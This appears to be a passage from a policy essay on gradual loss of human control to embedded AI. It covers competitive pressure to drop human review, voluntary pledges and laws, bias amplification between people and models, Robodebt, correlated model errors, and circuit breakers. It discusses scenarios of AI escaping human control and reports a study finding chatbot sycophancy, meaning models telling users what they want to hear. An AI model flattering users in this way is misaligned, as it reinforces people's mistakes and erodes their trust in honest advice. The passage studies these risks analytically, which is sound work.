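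Neither lender needs fully autonomous AI for this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that unaided workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams mostly defer to the AI and the teams still outperform unaided workers, other firms have a reason to copy them.

Competition doesn't always lower standards. Critch himself cites policy research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that its effect probably differs between industries. Cruise's loss of its licence suggests that carelessness can be expensive, but this is less likely for a lender, because outsiders rarely see when it wrongly refuses a loan.

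The argument from competition is weak for public services, even though some of the best-documented failures happened in them. People in Arkansas, for example, could not take their home care claims to a competing Medicaid agency. An agency with no rivals may still drop checks to save money, but if the legislature pays for the checks, the agency can keep them without losing customers.

Also, removing a human reviewer does harm only if the reviewer was catching mistakes that the software would miss. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people might make a grave mistake by refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably serves their interests. His argument is persuasive where researchers have compared AI with people, as they have with Waymo's cars and human drivers, but few offices keep the records needed for such a comparison.

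### Who has a reason to stop

A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes has too little reason to keep a check. Davidson replies that the heads of the leading AI companies and of the US and Chinese governments have more reason, because they too would lose power if AI systems escaped human control altogether. There are only a few dozen of these people, and they deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if cheating ends the cooperation.

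How well this works depends on how soon cheating comes to light. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year while both keep a limit. One that secretly breaks it earns 5 a year until the other finds out, after which both abandon the limit and earn 1 a year. If each company counts next year's earnings at 80% of this year's, and so on into the future, the totals are:

| Choice | Present value of earnings |
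|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 15 |
| Break it, and the rival finds out after one year | 9 |
| Break it, and the rival finds out after three years | 14.8 |
| Break it, and the rival finds out after four years | 16.8 |

With these numbers, the companies can sustain the limit on their own as long as neither can hide a breach for more than three years. ETS used its faulty exam software for three years while government officials were looking at the results, so a breach could plausibly stay hidden that long.

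Davidson's objection is strong for frontier models, because few companies can build them and governments know which ones they are. It applies much less to embedded AI, because the same few dozen people could agree on how fast to develop models and still have no say in whether thousands of lenders and hospitals check what the models produce.

### How dependence protects a system

As people come to rely on an unchecked system, fewer of them want to restore the check. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said that reversing this would eventually become impossible because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it.

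Alternatives to AI can start to disappear before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If a hospital stops training people to read scans because it expects software to do so, it will need the software even if the software works poorly. Critch writes that engineers often patch problems in a tightly coupled system by adding more tight connections, which makes the system harder to take apart.

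A company can also avoid regulation by making voters depend on its service. Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, argue that firms can do this through irreversible investments in technology, without lobbying or persuading anyone. Suppose a service is worth 8 to voters if a person reviews its decisions and 6 if nobody does. If the company builds the service so that nobody can add review later, voters must choose between 6 and nothing, so they keep it. Threatening to ban the service wouldn't stop the company, because it can foresee that voters wouldn't carry out the threat.

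This mechanism complicates the case against competition. Gratton and Lee find that a firm's power to escape regulation in this way matches standard measures of its market power. If a close rival already sells the reviewed version, voters lose little by banning the unreviewed one. So competition may push a firm to drop its checks but also make it easier for a government to punish the firm for doing so. For example, a lender with many rivals is easier to shut down than the only supplier of software to every hospital in a country.

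Davidson thinks a gradual loss of control is less urgent than a sudden one, because people can study the problem as it develops and use better AI to solve it. It is reasonable to expect people to learn more over time, but the argument seems optimistic given Collingridge's dilemma, which suggests that changing course will be harder by then. Whether Davidson is right depends on whether people learn faster than they become dependent on AI. A hospital that has kept its trained staff is in a much better position than one that hasn't.

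### Whether the public would lose its voice

The fourth premise is the most speculative, because it assumes that AI replaces much human labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing citizens and citizens have less influence over them. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income might relieve poverty, but it would no longer need taxes from the people who depended on it.

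Davidson objects that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He concludes that power would probably become concentrated among a few people, but that humanity as a whole would not lose it. That is a good reply to the claim about extinction, but it does little for someone who has wrongly lost home care, since that person is unlikely to be among the few owners with influence.

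In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why AI systems would collude against humans when Chinese and American systems are unlikely to cooperate much with each other. He expects checks and balances to last. But neither Kulveit nor Critch assumes collusion. In their accounts, rivalry causes the trouble, and a lack of cooperation between Chinese and American systems would give both governments more reason to remove whatever slows them down.

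A more serious objection is that the public would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat society as a passive onlooker and consider only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance this time, partly because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

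Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries within an overall trend towards fragility. Jedlička's evidence is mixed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. Resistance also tends to come from people who know what they stand to lose, as the screenwriters did, whereas someone wrongly refused a loan often doesn't know the refusal was wrong.

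### Pledges that depended on rivals

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safety measures each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

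Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, after two years and five months. It explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). This nearly restates the first premise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy replaced the automatic trigger with more flexible responses and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

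This is good evidence that a voluntary limit can fail for the reason Critch and Kulveit give, but it is one company's account of its own motives, and blaming rivals is convenient. A pledge can also show legislators what to require, even if the company later weakens it. GovAI notes that company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

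The September 2026 calls to slow down have so far had little effect on the pace of AI development, apart from Anthropic's delay in training its latest model and its 14-day waiting period.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None of these caps the speed of development or restricts where anyone may use a model.

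Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a light-touch approach that the administration chose despite mounting calls for regulation. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

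The companies have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. In early December neither deadline had arrived, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

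The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from companies in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. They covered testing, sharing information and identifying AI-generated content. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, companies made progress on testing and security but less on publicly reporting what their systems could do. In late 2024, shortly before a new president took office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would continue, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from the pledge, since a company that sells software has its own reasons to test it.

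### Laws on use and laws on development

A law can remove the disadvantage of being the only careful firm, because it applies to rivals too. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing this for embedded AI. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and migration. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act also mentions automation bias, which probably weakened the reviews at ETS.

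Those duties were scheduled to begin in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

The postponement fits the argument from competition, since European politicians had worried openly that regulation was holding back their companies. But the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were also late, and enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet would have achieved little. The delay will have effects after it ends, because it lets more systems onto the market before the duties begin. Those systems will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August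 2030.

In early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Effect on development or release | Effect on how organisations use AI |
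|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers must meet requirements before selling a high-risk system; no limit on the pace of capability | Conditions on use in listed areas, including human oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | None directly |
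| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | None directly, but developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The American proposals would restrict what companies may build or release. Once the government had allowed a model, a benefits office could still use it for every decision and dismiss its reviewers. The SAFE AI Act might limit such an office indirectly, if developers who feared lawsuits restricted what their customers could do. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

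### Three older cases of restraint

People have sometimes held back from a technology they could use. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from researchers who broke them.

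The pause lasted only months and ended before there was an industry to oppose it. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in 1976. In 1977, while several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work. The rule they broke was much milder than the complete halt, which scientists had obeyed when there was little to win.

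The norm against heritable human genome editing, which makes genetic changes that children can pass on, has lasted longer. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

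Clinics have given up little money by obeying this rule, because parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos. That may be changing, since in 2025 a San Francisco company, Preventive, raised about $30 million for research into editing embryos safely. Violations are also harder to detect than they seem. The world learned of the gene-edited twins largely because He Jiankui wanted credit for them, and a clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice for years.

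In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit involves very few parties and requires them to give up almost nothing, since neither leader had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. But the statement provides no means of inspection, and software inside a command system is much harder to see than a missile silo. The limit's survival so far is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if either side saw an advantage in breaking it.

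The statement also does not rule out AI in the warning systems that inform the decision. Critch imagines countries where people monitor an automated detector, with instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. The detector malfunctions, the people believe it, and a war begins with humans formally in control. The exam reviewers at ETS were in a similar position, though they had far more time to think.

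### What made those limits hold

The limits that held best had at least one of three features, and usually more: few parties, breaches that others could see, and little profit at stake. No single feature was essential. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, for instance, but the high chance of disgrace and prison deters people from trying.

Profit and visibility work against each other in a simple way. Breaking a limit pays if

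yearly saving > chance of discovery in a year × penalty

If a bank saves $2 million a year by dismissing its reviewers, and a regulator has a 5% chance of noticing, the penalty must be at least $40 million to deter it. If the chance of noticing were 50%, $4 million would be enough. A law that makes breaches easier to notice can therefore deter them as much as one that makes penalties ten times larger, and it may be easier to pass.

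The limits that matter most for embedded AI lack all three features. Thousands of organisations would have to keep them. Compliance would be hard to check, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation after five seconds leaves much the same record as one who agrees after careful thought. And keeping the review means giving up a saving every year, whereas the scientists of 1974 gave up a few months of experiments.

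Embedded AI has one advantage over those cases, however, because limits on it can still help when some companies ignore them. A limit on dangerous pathogens may fail if a single laboratory breaks it, and if each of 20 laboratories has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. If 80% of lenders keep the checks on their lending software, their customers still have protection, and the damage comes mostly from the other 20%. But those 20% could offer cheaper loans and take over the market.

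Governments could also give embedded AI some of the features it lacks. They could require organizations to record review times and run tests with known errors, so that inspections would reveal a breach. They could reduce the number of parties involved by regulating suppliers, since a few companies provide the software that many hospitals and banks use. A supplier could build in a minimum review time that customers couldn't switch off. The rule would have to apply to all suppliers, because one that did this alone would probably lose business to its competitors.

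## Do AI systems multiply human errors or reduce them?

The case for adopting AI gradually is stronger if AI multiplies human mistakes, because every sector that waits then avoids some damage. If AI mostly reduces mistakes, waiting itself does harm, as Gans and the RAND researchers argue. The argument about competition also depends on the answer, since it holds only if dropping human checks does harm. The case for slowing frontier models depends less on it, because supporters mainly worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

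Well-tested AI often makes fewer mistakes than people. But it can also multiply errors by strengthening a slight human bias, repeating one wrong rule thousands of times, or causing several checks to miss the same case.

### How a slight bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced one bias from people into a model and then to other people. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

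The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It labelled 65% of them "more sad". The same model trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human data.

Another 50 people then did the task alongside the model. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change theirs. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of the model's answers, and 61% of the time by the last of six rounds with it. Both figures count only their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer about the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

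Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in the model's place, and the bias did not grow:

| Share judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) | Chain with a model | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% | 53% |
| Model or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
| New people, on their own | 50% | 51% |
| The same new people, while seeing those answers | 56% on average | 51% on average |

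The model exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy as well as biased. In an extreme case, the researchers trained the model on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The model learned to answer "more sad" every time, because nothing in the faces could help predict a random label and this answer matched 53% of them. Answering "more sad" only 53% of the time would have matched about half. When the labels were accurate except for a 3% bias, the model's bias stayed at 3%.

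A model trained on an organisation's past decisions may therefore exaggerate its staff's tendencies most where the staff were least consistent. If caseworkers often disagree about borderline disability claims but refuse slightly more than they approve, a model trained to predict their decisions could refuse nearly all of those claims.

People also trusted the model more than they trusted one another. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, but in 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers told people that another person's answers came from an AI, the figure rose to 32%.

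In a second experiment, people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share made people's estimates more biased, and an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Both algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. So learning from an algorithm can improve people's judgement as well as worsen it, and people are poor at noticing which has happened.

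A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. People were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

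These are laboratory results about quick judgements with little at stake. In the experiments with faces and dots, people saw the algorithm's answer but not the correct one, so they had no good way to tell that it was biased. A radiologist who later sees a biopsy result can unlearn a bad habit, but a benefits reviewer who never hears what happened to an applicant may not. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the bias lasts or train a second model on the newly biased people's judgements, so their results cover one round of the feedback loop and don't show that bias keeps growing.

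Even one turn is a problem for human review. A common safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, but people in the face experiment did that and still picked up the AI's bias. Reviewers who share that bias would overrule the system less often, and a manager tracking how often they did so could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the system.

A chatbot can also reinforce a user's mistake. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng's group found it in all the leading models they examined. It made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, but more trusting of the AI.

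### One wrong rule and 433,000 people

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

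The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the flaw arises because many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread the A$13,000 over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, and flag that amount as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

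The person then had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme treated anyone who didn't as owing the debt. The government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and sent private debt collectors after some people.

According to Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department removed human staff from the process to start as many debt cases in a week as it usually did in a year. By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each.

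Difficulty finding the error does little to explain why the scheme lasted so long. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Ministers expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching.

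Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The department had paused the scheme that January to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department restarted it. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law.

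In the meantime, a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the rule went on producing debts for other people. Many of them were poor or vulnerable, and badly placed to challenge a government demand.

Estimates of the damage an error causes should also include the harm done between its detection and the system's shutdown. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for almost three more years. Better monitoring would have achieved little without someone willing to act on it and able to stop the scheme.

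Repair has taken even longer. The government cancelled the debts and promised refunds, then paid A$112 million to settle a class action in 2021. Documents published by the Royal Commission led to new claims that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. These claims never went to trial, but in June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The last payments are due in July 2028, and some will go to people who became mentally ill after a relative died partly because of a Robodebt demand.

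Robodebt wasn't AI in the modern sense, since its central step was simply dividing a year's income by 26. The case is strong evidence that automation can repeat a human mistake on a huge scale, but it isn't evidence of how often modern AI would make such a mistake. A language model that read people's payslips might have detected that their work was irregular. Slowing frontier models wouldn't have affected Robodebt, but a limit on scope could have prevented much of the harm if it had required a person with enough time and authority to approve each demand.

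The scheme's fault was also unusually easy to see because the rule was so simple that lawyers could object to it from a description alone. They would have no such description of a model that learns its own rule from old cases. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission warned that future schemes could be even more disastrous, because AI works at greater speed and scale and is harder to understand. That fear is reasonable, but because the scheme used a single rule for everyone, the government could work out whom it had harmed once it admitted that the rule was wrong. Nobody would have had a list of those people if thousands of caseworkers had each made their own mistakes.

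### When three checks are worth little more than one

Organisations often guard against mistakes by checking work more than once. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are copies of the same system and always miss the same errors, one in ten gets through.

This matters even if the reviewers aren't identical. If 1% of errors are invisible to all three and their other misses are independent, about 107 of the 10,000 errors get through, more than ten times as many as if all their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never bring the number below 100.

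Kim, Garg and colleagues examined whether different companies' models fail independently in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

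Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. If that pattern continues, an organisation that buys the two best models on the market may get less protection from the second than it expects. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

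They then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. That comparison exaggerates the harm, which depends on how many suitable applicants every model rejects. Some applicants are unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would also agree about many of them.

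*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) offers a way to choose models that fail together less often. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly 38 models write by running their answers to 100 open-ended prompts through file-compression software, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then tested whether this similarity predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

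Pairs of models that wrote less alike failed together less often, though the difference was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the relationship ran in the same direction on all ten sets but was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. A hospital could compare how two models write to rule out a second model that is nearly a copy of the first. But even the pairs that wrote least alike failed together more often than the researchers' baseline predicted.

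### How much correlation is too much

All these results depend on what researchers would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the choice of baseline can create or remove the appearance of a monoculture. Suppose every model gets all the easy half of a test right and 40% of the hard half wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20% of the questions overall, so a baseline that treats all questions as equally hard predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4% of them. The real figure is 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4), even though neither model has influenced the other and they share no flaw beyond finding the same questions hard.

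When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the correlation among the roughly 71 models in Kim's first data set disappeared, and some of it reversed. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation. Tieman and Markou's baseline allows for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model can still look like correlated failure.

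Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a blind spot shared by all the models for a set of hard questions, because they usually have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models showed little excess correlation when compared only with one another, but more as other companies' models were added. They could not tell whether the first data set contained a real monoculture. In the larger one, some correlation remained and seemed to depend on who had built the models.

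This is a good objection to calling every shared error a sign of monoculture, but it doesn't make shared errors less harmful. In the example above, the two checks fail together on 8% of questions whatever the cause, though the cause does affect which remedy would work. If three lenders' models wrongly refuse someone because the application lacks important information, a fourth model won't help, but a phone call to the applicant might. If the models are wrong because their developers used the same data, a model built on different data could correct the mistake.

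Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for correlated errors in AI forecasts and for signs that these errors were spreading to people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, estimated the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. By the standard formula, three forecasts with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

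The measure itself produces part of that correlation. Two forecasters who said "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be equally wrong about every event. Events that surprise everyone also make errors correlate. The result shows that asking three models adds little protection against surprises, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is specific to AI.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for the shift towards the truth, Spiro found no clear influence from the models, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

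The result doesn't contradict Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, and they eventually learn whether they were right, so they had a reason to distrust the models and a way to correct themselves. Spiro also found that the crowd's errors before ChatGPT followed much the same pattern across five topics as the models' errors. With so few topics this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models learn their biases from people.

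### Fewer errors on average, but a worse worst year

Some of the best evidence that AI reduces errors comes from breast-cancer screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists who worked without it. They therefore missed 195 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 262, about a quarter fewer. The full results (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) showed no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

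This evidence is stronger than the laboratory studies for judging whether AI helps in practice, because it comes from real patients whom the researchers assigned at random. Waymo's injury-crash rate, less than a fifth of the human benchmark, also suggests that AI helps. Anyone who argues that AI generally multiplies errors has to explain these results, and the experiments on faces don't explain them. In those experiments, the model learned from biased data and people got no correction, whereas cancer screening and driving both provide later evidence of mistakes.

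But a system can lower the average number of errors and still raise the chance of a very large number at once. Suppose 100 clinics together see 10,000 cancers a year. Without AI, they miss 26.2% of them, the rate in the Swedish trial. Different radiologists miss different cancers, so the total stays close to 2,620 and would rarely exceed about 2,750 by chance. With AI, the clinics miss 19.5%. Now suppose they all use the same product, and one year in 50 a faulty update makes it miss 60% of cancers before anyone notices. The trial provides no evidence of such a fault, so the one-in-50 and 60% figures are only illustrative.

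| | Missed in an ordinary year | Missed in a bad year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,620 | About 2,750 | 2,620 |
| One AI product in all clinics | 1,950 | 6,000 (one year in 50) | 2,031 |
| Two AI products, each in half the clinics | 1,950 | 3,975 (about one year in 25) | 2,031 |

On average, AI prevents almost 600 missed cancers a year, even counting the occasional disaster. The clinics would do better without AI only if the bad year came more often than about one year in six. But the worst year with a single product is more than twice as bad as any year they would normally see without AI.

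Splitting the clinics between two products doesn't change the average, but it makes bad years milder and more frequent. If the products' faults were independent, both would fail in the same year only about once in 2,500 years. Kim's results are a reason to doubt that independence, especially if both suppliers build on similar models.

How much weight the worst year deserves depends on whether errors do more damage when they happen together. A missed cancer is about as bad for the patient whether or not thousands of patients at other clinics are in the same position, so in screening the average record should matter most. If one bank misjudges its loans, others can take over its customers, but if all banks make the same misjudgement at once, none is left to do so. In a sector like banking, a system with a better average record can therefore still be the worse choice.

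A rare failure can also affect the same people every year. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes models that are accurate overall but all fail on a group missing from their shared training data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to such a group, a random sample of 2,000 records has a 13.5% chance of including none of them. If that sample included none, three suppliers who trained on it would all miss the group. If each supplier collected its own 2,000 records, the chance that all three samples missed the group would be about 0.25%.

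If a model gets everyone in that group wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which few buyers would notice. But the error rate for people in the group is 100%, and applying elsewhere doesn't help them. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data with different random settings can reduce some shared errors, but not those caused by a lack of necessary examples in the data.

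### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence on average errors would come from more trials like the Swedish one, in lending, benefits and other office work. An agency could randomly assign cases to staff with and without AI, then have independent experts re-examine a sample from each group without knowing which was which. The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, because people rarely complain about a mistake in their favour. It should also include cases where people never replied, since under Robodebt their silence made the false debts look correct.

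Employers could find out whether AI strengthens biases at work by testing reviewers on cases with known answers before they start using a system, and again every few months with the system switched off. Reviewers whose mistakes came to resemble the system's would have absorbed its bias, while those who became more accurate would have learned something useful from it. The tests might also reveal a loss of skill, which needs different remedies.

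Correlated failure is harder to study from outside because each lender knows only its own decisions. A regulator could take a set of realistic applications whose correct decisions were agreed in advance, send it to every lender, and count the good applicants that every lender refused. Giving the same set to human loan officers would provide a fairer baseline than random guessing and show whether the cases were hard for everyone or only for AI.

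Very large failures are the hardest to measure because they are rare. A two-year trial has only about a 4% chance of including a fault that strikes one year in 50. Showing with 95% confidence that such faults are rarer than that would take about 150 years of records without one. A hundred clinics could collect 150 clinic-years in 18 months, but if they all used the same product, they would have only 18 months of evidence about a fault that affects them all. Since nobody can wait 150 years, developers and regulators would have to provoke such failures, for example by installing a faulty update on a test copy of the system and measuring how many wrong results the staff miss.

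## Do brakes on speed stop a failure from spreading?

Stock exchanges and software companies have already had failures that spread faster than people could follow, and several happened with a brake in place. Most involved simple rules rather than AI, but they are still the best evidence on whether slowing an embedded AI system's actions would contain a failure.

The oldest of these brakes is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% in one day the year before.

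### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the futures regulator, traces the fall to one automated sale made when traders were already nervous.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company had sold that many in a day once before, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. This time it used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

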